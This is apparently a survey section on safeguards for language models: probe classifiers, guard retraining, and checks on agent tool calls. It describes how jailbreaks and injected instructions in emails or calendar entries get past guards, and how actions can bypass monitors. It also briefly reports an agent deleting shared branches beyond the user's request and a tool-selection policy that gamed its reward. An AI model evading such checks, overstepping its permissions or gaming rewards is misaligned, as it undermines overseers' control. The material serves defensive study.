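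A probe adds very little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads all 46 layers, with 4,096 activations each, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

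Cunningham and colleagues had tried the idea earlier on prompts about biological weapons. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, because a few dangerous sentences hardly affect the average of a long text. A probe that used the highest value of a moving average of its scores did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

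The 2026 version made two changes to the training. The first is smoothing. An isolated word can push the score up by accident, so the probe learns from averages over 16 consecutive tokens, and only a sustained run of suspicious tokens produces a high score. In production, the system uses an exponential moving average instead:

new average = *α* × current score + (1 − *α*) × previous average

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old scores lose influence. The system has to store only one number between tokens.

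The other change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to ask for something dangerous. An ordinary loss pushes the probe to label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it settles on 50% for a paragraph that is entirely harmless. The weighted loss avoids this by giving each token a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

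*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ ÷ *τ*) ÷ (sum of exp(*z* ÷ *τ*) over all tokens)

The setting *τ* controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. In an invented exchange of three tokens with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2, where the opening looks harmless and the end suspicious, the last token gets 99.5% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
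|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has classified it correctly, and the weighted loss is close to zero. Equal weights would penalize the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the probe's flag on the last token is a false alarm that would have cut off the reply, and the weighted loss is about three times the ordinary loss.

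Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Using both also beat the loss from the 2025 output classifier, which had relied on the highest score so far. Reading every layer worked better than reading a few. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody had adapted them to the probe.

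Later work kept the weighted loss but improved the labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The researchers divided conversations into chunks and labeled each one, so the probe could learn where the harm begins and ends. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Both were allowed to flag up to 5% of the harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult set.

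### The combined system

In Anthropic's final design, a probe watches every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the pipeline sends the exchange to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −2. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. If the classifier instead gave it −5, a stronger indication that the exchange was harmless, the final score would be −0.60. With a threshold of zero (also invented), the pipeline would block the exchange in the first case and allow it in the second.

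Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe combined with one small classifier did better than two classifiers combined and used less compute.

The cost formula explains most of the saving. The probe costs almost nothing to run and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade costs about 0.055 on the earlier scale. That is about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports. Anthropic estimates that the guards would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

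Google reached a similar design at about the same time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the guards on Google's public Gemini models. In the paper's cascade, the probe allows prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margin of error was wide.

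### Four systems compared

The table shows the results for Anthropic's four systems in order of development. Compute is relative to that of the separate classifiers, and vulnerabilities are the serious ones defined above.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
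| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The 0.073% in the top row and the 0.38% from 2025 both describe separate input and output classifiers, but they come from different systems and Anthropic measured them differently. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for the chemical-weapons classifiers. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic that a later CBRN version refused in its first week of use. That version had a smaller output classifier and stricter limits on false blocks, with thresholds that let it refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic had said in May 2025 that its production classifiers would aim for fewer false blocks than those in the public challenge, and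 might be less robust as a result.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the final system reduced refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with 0.073%, the reduction is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its rate was also measured over a month in shadow mode instead of a week of live use. The reduction in compute is much better established, since it follows from the design and is too large to be explained by differences in baseline or measurement.

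### Is the final system really harder to break?

In the table, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the last rate is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt is an independent trial, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the 1.87 measured for the separate classifiers. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in the final system's favor about 15% of the time.

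Together, the three systems with exchange classifiers had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the two designs were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favor of exchange classifiers about 4.5% of the time. That figure is too low because it treats attempts as independent, when one person may make thousands of similar ones. The results are moderate evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, but the counts are far too small to rank the three newer systems against each other.

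The conditions also changed between tests. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions and grading guides for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for techniques that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some. The practice material and larger reward should make weaknesses easier to find, which would make the low counts more impressive. Lower pay for partial successes may have made some weaknesses harder to find, including serious ones, since a technique that answers six of eight questions still counts as a serious vulnerability. The protected models also differed, ranging from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

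A more important problem is that the results depend on who took part. No one in the bounty program found a technique that made the cascade of two exchange classifiers allow answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but those hours came from the same kind of bounty program.

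Anthropic argues that a probe would be harder to evade because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues had pointed out that a probe might be weaker under direct attack because it is part of the model the attacker is already manipulating. Kramár and colleagues found that their own improvements to probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. Anthropic's bounty program tested the probe only as part of the whole system, so its results don't show how well the probe resists attack on its own.

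Automated attacks have since shown how much a bounty program can miss. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that in 2026 the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

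## 2024 to 2026: why guards lose accuracy and how they are retrained

Benchmarks and bounty programs measure a guard at one moment, but attacks and ordinary requests keep changing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly a guard loses accuracy, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. The miss rate of a classifier trained only on the first month of data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The data only approximates real traffic, because the researchers estimated the popularity of most jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them.

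### Three causes of decline

When developers train models to resist one jailbreak, attackers look for another, and the new one may not resemble anything in the guard's training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same requests with three jailbreak techniques, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. People wrote the 2023 jailbreaks to fool chatbots, before the classifier that Piet and colleagues tested existed. A guard that people attack directly probably loses accuracy faster than that classifier did.

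Legitimate users also find new uses for chatbots, and a guard may mistake an unfamiliar kind of request for an attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells. On a test set that came mostly from customers' traffic, the March 2026 version caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, a problem that tracking only missed harmful requests would not reveal.

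The product may also gain functions, and Kim and colleagues point out that each new tool, memory store or source of outside data gives attackers another way in. A guard built for chat may lack the information it needs to detect these attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) notes that Llama Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 accept only text and cannot process the tool descriptions needed to recognize some attacks on agents.

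*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three public prompt-injection guards as they moved from chat messages to documents. It set each guard's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds for instructions hidden in emails and tables. Two of the guards each missed 69% of the hidden instructions that redirected the model without any harmful wording. A guard's miss rate may therefore jump as soon as a shop lets its support agent read email attachments.

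Knowing why a guard lost accuracy helps in choosing the fix. New attacks require new harmful training examples, while new user habits require new harmless ones. When the system gains a new function, the guard may need to receive different information, which retraining on chat messages cannot provide.

### Why a fixed test set says little

Test prompts often resemble the training data too closely. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts and measured how often a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, this happened 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means about 22 times as many wrong rankings. One reason is that some datasets, such as a collection of office emails, are entirely harmless and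 others are entirely malicious, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the same problem in guards on the market. Every guard it tested was less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. The most consistent guard lost 6.5 percentage points, while Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

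A test set also gives each attack a single attempt, whereas a real attacker can try again. If each attempt gets past the guard with probability *m*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

The guard in the example of a million requests a day misses 5% of harmful requests. An attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting past it at least once, and one who made 60 would have a 95% chance.

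Real attempts to get past a guard are not independent, because a guard that blocks one version of a request will probably block similar versions. This slows the attacker down, but the attacker can also learn from each block what to change, and a technique that works can be reused and shared. A guard's security therefore depends on how hard it is to find one such technique, which the average miss rate on old prompts predicts poorly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates were above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority of the 12.

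### Rapid response

If no guard can withstand every attack, a company can still limit how long each attack works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed updating the guard as soon as someone notices a new jailbreak. Their best method has four steps:

1. The company finds one or more successful examples of the new attack, for instance by checking replies after sending them.
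2. A language model summarizes the technique and writes variants that apply it to other harmful requests. The researchers ran this step 1,000 times for each technique.
3. The company trains the guard on the examples, the variants and ordinary harmless requests.
4. It adjusts the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate where it was, and puts the new version into service.

The researchers tested this on six kinds of attack against three language models, with Llama Guard 2 as the input guard. They also tried four alternatives to training the guard:

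- writing text patterns that match the attack
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- putting the five most similar known attacks into the guard's own prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the user's message

After retraining on one example of each attack, the guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that it had not trained on, the factor was more than 15. Text patterns also worked well on the original attacks but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the guard did.

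Without the generated variants, 12% of attacks still got past the retrained guard, averaged over original and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants, about 1.3% did.

Every method increased refusals of harmless requests, but retraining increased them least. The comparison was somewhat biased toward retraining because the harmless training and test requests both came from WildChat. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody adapted them to defeat the updated guards.

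Rapid response cannot undo harm done before the update. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer can do serious damage.

### Continual updates in 2025 and 2026

Piet and colleagues updated a guard without human labels after the first month. Each week their classifier labeled the new requests, and they retrained it on its own labels. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, the unchanged classifier caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining on correct labels gave the same result. The method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the classifier labeled most of each week's new ones correctly.

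The classifier missed most attacks that were entirely new. For two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, it caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies, while a slower check caught 79% and 51%. The slower check starts from a harmful reply and tests whether the same technique also makes a model answer other harmful questions. It can therefore find attacks with unfamiliar wording, but only after at least one has succeeded.

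AdaptiveGuard, built by Yang and colleagues, starts an update when a request looks unlike its training data. It typically needed only two small training steps to reach its best performance on a new attack. However, harmful requests can look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, nothing in the wording seemed unusual, so the system never started an update.

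Sangfor has people confirm each new threat and automates most of the remaining work. Staff supply at least 30 examples, which language models use to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Checks remove the faulty ones, and the company retrains the guard. The software approves the new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful requests caught.

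An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language that the models that write examples handled poorly.

The table compares the March version with the guard after it had trained on each kind of request.

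| Kind of request | Harmful caught, before | Harmful caught, after | False-block rate, before | False-block rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

These are large improvements on real customers' requests, but they don't show how well the guard would work against someone who adapted to the new version. The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude any time the attack went unnoticed.

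### Estimating misses from allowed traffic

A log of blocks contains only what the guard caught, so an attack that gets past the guard every time never appears in it. If attackers switch from an old technique to one that always works, the number of blocks falls, and the company may conclude that fewer people are attacking it.

Reviewers therefore have to read some of the allowed requests. Suppose that, on the service with a million requests a day, they read a random 10,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of allowed requests is harmful, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians take this value of *p* as the 95% upper limit, so the service could still miss about 300 harmful requests a day.

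The example has only 100 harmful requests a day, so the clean sample could come from a guard that caught none of them. To bring the limit down to the true figure of five misses a day, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 requests and find nothing harmful. This assumes they recognize every harmful request they read.

Reviewers can get a better estimate by reading more of the requests that the guard allowed but scored as fairly suspicious. They then correct for the uneven sampling by giving each harmful request they find a weight:

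weight = 1 ÷ chance that the request was in the sample

The sum of the weights is the estimated number of misses. Suppose four of the five misses are among the 10,000 allowed requests with the highest scores, and reviewers read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 989,000.

| | Random sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Requests read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of finding at least one miss | 5% | 94% |
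| Usual estimate | 0 | about 4 |
| Average estimate over many days | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 22 | 14 |

On a typical day, reviewers find two of the four high-scoring misses, and each counts as two because its chance of selection was one half. They find the fifth miss only about once in 198 days, and on that day it counts as 198. The estimate is therefore right on average but varies a great deal from day to day.

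*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this kind of sampling for online posts, with a language model as the labeler. The risk score affects only which posts enter the sample. Using it as a label would make the estimate repeat the errors it was supposed to measure.

Weighted sampling helps only if missed attacks tend to have high scores, and Biswas found some that did not. Their average scores were roughly 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the guards rated them almost certainly harmless. Reviewers who read only high-scoring requests would never find such attacks. Adding a random sample helps a little, but even if reviewers found no attacks among 5,000 low-scoring requests, the guards could still be missing about 590 a day.

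A second, different guard can help find these cases. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves any jailbreak its input guard missed but its output guard caught, for use in weekly or monthly updates. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested Llama Guard on 49 prompts that had been altered to fool a different guard, and it flagged 37 of them. In a separate test where the attacker had full access to both guards, both rated 11 of 20 prompts safe.

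Leong also tested an automatic alarm that compares the latest 100 scores with a set from normal traffic. It detected 87% of artificial changes in traffic, after about 40 requests on average. Those changes replaced harmless traffic with mostly harmful prompts. A hundred harmful requests in a million would barely affect the scores, so such an alarm is more likely to detect a change in what users ask or a new product function than a rare attack. It does not show whether the guard has become less accurate, so someone still has to check the requests.

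### The dangers of retraining on production data

A guard retrained on its own labels may repeat its mistakes, because any new attack it classifies as harmless becomes a training example of a harmless request. In tests by Piet and colleagues, self-labeling became unreliable when the initial classifier had only a week of training data. At a 1% false-block rate, the self-labeled classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while a classifier that the team never updated caught 98.0%. The remedy is to have people label a sample that includes random requests, as in OpenAI's 2022 active-learning loop, and suspected misses from other guards.

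Attackers may also plant misleading data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated user feedback and tampered monitoring data among the ways to poison a live system. The damage might not appear until later. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) examines attacks on image classifiers in which manipulated data from one round of training is meant to harm later rounds. Sangfor's main protection is having staff confirm each threat before training starts. It also trains every version from the same original model instead of updating the previous guard, so it can discard a bad round completely. A company that trains directly on user feedback could limit how much any one account contributes.

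A guard may forget old attacks as it learns new ones. Sangfor prevents this by keeping training examples from every earlier threat and testing each new version on them. Its guard scored 96.7 on the first threat after the update for that threat and 96.2 five updates later. General accuracy varied more, with the score on OpenAI's public moderation test falling from 77.8 to 73.8 after the gambling update, then recovering to 76.8 two updates later. A company should therefore test on ordinary categories of harm as well as on past attacks. AdaptiveGuard uses fewer resources to limit forgetting because it changes only a small part of the model.

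Retraining can also increase false blocks. To counter this, Sangfor adds harmless requests on each new subject, such as questions about how to stop gambling, an approach similar to Anthropic's list of permitted topics. When the team trained only on examples that the old guard had misclassified or classified with low confidence, the new guard blocked 8.8% of harmless gambling requests, compared with 1.5% when it was trained on the usual mix of easy and difficult examples. The old guard had missed many harmful gambling requests, so the difficult examples were mostly harmful. Before releasing an update, a company can also run it in shadow mode and measure false blocks on current traffic. A staged release, like the one Uber uses for its guard, limits the number of users affected by errors not caught in testing.

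### When to change a threshold or a rule instead

Retraining is the slowest remedy and is sometimes unnecessary.

| Change | Speed | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Almost immediate | Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones | Trades misses for false blocks |
| Add a text pattern | Minutes to hours | The attack has a recognizable form | Altered versions may get through |
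| Edit a written policy | Minutes to hours | The company wants to forbid or permit a new topic | The guard may misread the policy or fail to recognize a disguised request |
| Retrain the guard | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor | The guard cannot tell the new cases apart | Needs good examples and new tests |

A company can decide whether a new threshold is enough by comparing the scores its guard gives to recent harmful and harmless requests. Biswas made this comparison for attacks that hide instructions in documents. One guard, a language model that followed written instructions, still separated the attacks from harmless text, so moving its threshold would have helped. The three trained guards gave overlapping scores to attacks and harmless documents. They missed between 68% and 100% of the attacks even with new thresholds chosen for those documents, so they needed better training.

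A company can also combine the methods by using a text pattern to stop the known form of an attack within hours while it generates variants and retrains the guard. Once the retrained guard catches the attack on its own, the company can remove the pattern, which might otherwise keep blocking harmless requests long after attackers stop using that attack.

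## 2025 and 2026: checking an agent's tool calls and asking for approval

An agent can do harm even when the user's message is harmless and nothing the agent writes would trigger a content filter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 article on the safeguards for the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

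A guard that reads only the user's message can't catch harm that comes from how the agent carries out the request. It can't catch prompt injection either, because the hidden instructions arrive only after the agent has started work.

### One injected instruction, step by step

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) traces an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in material such as emails and calendar entries. The user asks who else is invited to a networking event and asks for their email addresses and a summary. The event's description contains an instruction to send an email to an attacker's address. The attack succeeded in the logged run, in which the agent had no defenses.

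| Step | Possible check | Could it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the event | Input guard | No, the request is harmless |
| The calendar returns the description | Guard on tool results | Yes, if it recognizes the planted instruction |
| The agent reads the description | The agent's own training | Sometimes, more often in newer models |
| The agent proposes an email | Guard on tool calls | Yes, since the user asked only for information |
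| The pipeline asks for approval | A person | Yes, if the person reads the address |
| The agent writes its summary | Output guard | No, the email has already gone |

Checking tool calls is easier here than checking tool results, because the guard only has to establish that the user never asked for an email. A guard on tool results has to recognize the planted text, which attackers can reword.

### AgentWarden: fast rules, then a small model

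*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, which limits the tools shown to an agent and then checks each call. An agent that summarizes documents gets 4 tools instead of the usual 15, so it cannot run system commands.

AgentWarden checks each call in two stages. First, fixed rules block all tools that run system commands or start further agents, and look for dangerous arguments, such as the location of stored passwords. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Calls that pass go to a small language model, which takes about 800 milliseconds. AgentWarden skips the model for tools it classes as safe, such as web search, to save time and avoid false blocks.

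Sidik and Rokach trained the model on 273 labeled calls, of which 95% were examples to block and only about 14 were examples to allow. The model got a perfect test score, but on only 11 cases. They estimate that a production model would need at least 2,000 to 5,000 balanced examples. In a trial of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked 117 of 447 calls. The rules against system commands and new agents accounted for 78 of these, and about 22 of the other 39 were harmless attempts to write a file.

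AgentWarden also logs its blocks and uses them to train a policy that chooses which tools to offer for each kind of task. The training reward is

reward = task success − 0.3 × share of offered tools left unused − 5 × number of blocks

The policy was meant to learn to offer only the tools the agent needs, but it learned to offer a single tool, memory search, for every kind of task. The researchers attribute this to rewarding the policy for offering few tools on simulated tasks. AgentWarden now reverts to fixed tool lists when it detects the problem.

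On AgentDojo, AgentWarden reduced the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. This may be because many of the tool calls that the attacks cause, such as sending an email, use ordinary tools in ordinary ways and look wrong only when compared with the user's request. Sidik and Rokach instead explain that the attacks arrive in tool results, which AgentWarden does not check. That explanation seems less likely because the attacks still need a tool call to do damage.

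### ElephantBroker: approval and evidence as outcomes

AgentWarden can only allow or block a call. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system with five outcomes: pass, warn (allow and log), block, require approval and require evidence. When evidence is required, the agent must supply proof, such as a test result, before the action goes ahead.

The system sorts actions into ten types, including payments, data access and code changes, and the operator sets a minimum level of oversight for each. Other checks look for forbidden phrases, similarity to known bad actions and missing approvals. The stricter result applies:

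final decision = max(minimum for this type of action, result of the safety checks)

Suppose a coding agent tries to release a new version of a program. The safety checks find nothing wrong, but the operator has set code changes in production to require approval, so the release waits. A technical lead reads the test results and approves, and the system stores the approval as evidence for later checks. If the company has frozen all releases that week, a fixed rule blocks the release, and no approval can override the rule. Three warnings within five turns make the checks stricter for the rest of the session, to hinder an agent that keeps testing the limits.

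ElephantBroker first enforces its rules by adding them to the agent's instructions. The developers estimate that this works about 95% of the time, so a second mechanism intercepts tool calls before they run. More than 2,200 software tests confirm that the parts behave as designed, for example that a blocked call does not run. The tests don't measure how many attacks the guard recognizes or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

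### Checking each call against a plan

Shavit's study, published in November 2026, did measure both. It applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The audit works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request and the list of available tools into a plan. The plan names the necessary tools, restricts arguments that the request settles (such as a recipient), and records any order the steps must follow.
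2. Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the plan, which takes about 6 millionths of a second. It blocks a tool that is outside the plan or called too early, and flags arguments that do not fit.
3. Calls that only read the user's own data skip the comparison, because an attacker gains nothing until the agent writes or sends something. Fetching a web page still needs checking, since the address itself can carry data out.
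4. A reasoning model, called the guardian, re-examines flagged calls and can clear them. It reads the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool results, so planted text can reach it only if the agent copies it into a call. This takes about 3.6 seconds per flagged call.

In the networking example, the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

Shavit tested the audit by replaying logged AgentDojo runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without defenses, 45.7% of attacks on the 76 test tasks succeeded. The table shows how many attacks still reached a harmful step under the audit, and how many harmless tasks the audit interrupted. Flagged tasks include the blocked ones.

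| Version of the audit | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 3.0% | 40.8% | 32.9% |
| Full audit, reads skipped | 3.0% | 32.9% | 25.0% |
| Full audit, reads skipped, guardian added | 3.0% | 27.6% | 19.7% |
| No order of steps | 5.3% | 32.9% | 15.8% |
| No order of steps, reads skipped | 5.3% | 27.6% | 9.2% |
| No order of steps, reads skipped, guardian added | 5.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% |

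Skipping reads and adding the guardian reduced interruptions without letting any more attacks through. The full audit still blocked a call in 19.7% of harmless tasks. Dropping the rule on the order of steps cut that to 7.9%, but successful attacks rose by 2.3 percentage points. These figures come from one set of plans. Averaged over three sets, the version without ordering or the guardian let through 4.3% of attacks and blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks.

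In about 15% of harmless tasks, the plan left out a tool the agent turned out to need, which caused many false blocks. The guardian can correct some of these false blocks. In the full audit with reads skipped, it cleared 9 of 41 flagged harmless calls and none of 242 harmful ones.

AgentDojo's own tool filter, a much simpler defense, came close, letting through 6.5% of attacks. It has a language model choose the relevant tools before the run. The agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. Shavit does not claim to have beaten this result, because a replay can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish the task or carry out the attack.

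The attacks may also be out of date. In a live pilot with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defense, although with so few runs the true success rate could be as high as 14%. The study is good evidence that a plan made in advance can protect an agent that is easy to mislead. It doesn't measure how much a plan protects current agents, or how well it works against attackers who adapt to the audit.

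### What a command does when it runs

Even if a plan allows the right tool, the tool may do something unexpected. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command normally used to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. Each project's files define what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another.

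A system called Caper runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can undo file changes. It gives a short report of the changes to a language model, which compares them with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. The model takes about 3 seconds per command, and the sandbox adds half a second if the command is allowed.

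To test whether seeing the effects helps, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous coding tasks, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. When the model read only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report of effects, harm fell to 7.8% and blocked harmless twins to 1.0%. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without an approval step, in 14.8% to 18.8% with five guards that read text, and in 6.7% with Caper.

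The method can't undo a message that has left the computer, so the sandbox has no outside network access. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions, a case the tests did not cover.

### Actions that no guard checks

All these systems assume that an action passes through the guard. Toyoda and colleagues, whose list of routes around guards appeared earlier, also measured how many actions never reach a guard. They replayed 15 fixed actions under eight arrangements of guards, while a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what the computer did. They classified each action as checked by the guard, bypassing it, or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

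One arrangement, which combined the agent's own permission system with a gateway in front of its tools, checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, such as writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly. A guard in the kernel checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although a kernel guard can identify only the file or address an action touches, not the tool or request that led to it.

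The 15 actions used only four of the 15 possible routes, so the findings for the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. An action counts as checked even if the guard makes the wrong decision. However, Sidik and Rokach did find the problem in practice. One agent toolkit could run system commands directly on the host computer without producing a tool call, so AgentWarden had nothing to inspect.

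### How an approval pauses a run

When a guard can't resolve a case, the pipeline can refer it to a person. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer marks a tool, such as the order-cancellation tool described earlier, as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the toolkit records an interruption instead of running the tool. The application receives the interruptions and the saved state, marks each call as approved or rejected, and passes the state back to resume the run.

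The application can store the saved state in a database, so the decision may come hours later. The mechanism also works for calls from a second agent to which the first has delegated work. The toolkit does not check that a person took part in the decision, and the sample code in OpenAI's guide approves every interruption automatically. Circumstances can also change during the wait. For example, the shop might ship order 123 before its cancellation is approved, so the application needs to check the order again before it continues.

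### How carefully people read the prompts

Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they pay more attention to a description of the whole task than to individual commands.

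Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but it is harder to explain the decline over a session that way.

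Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 48% of users of the command-line version had set rules that allowed almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files.

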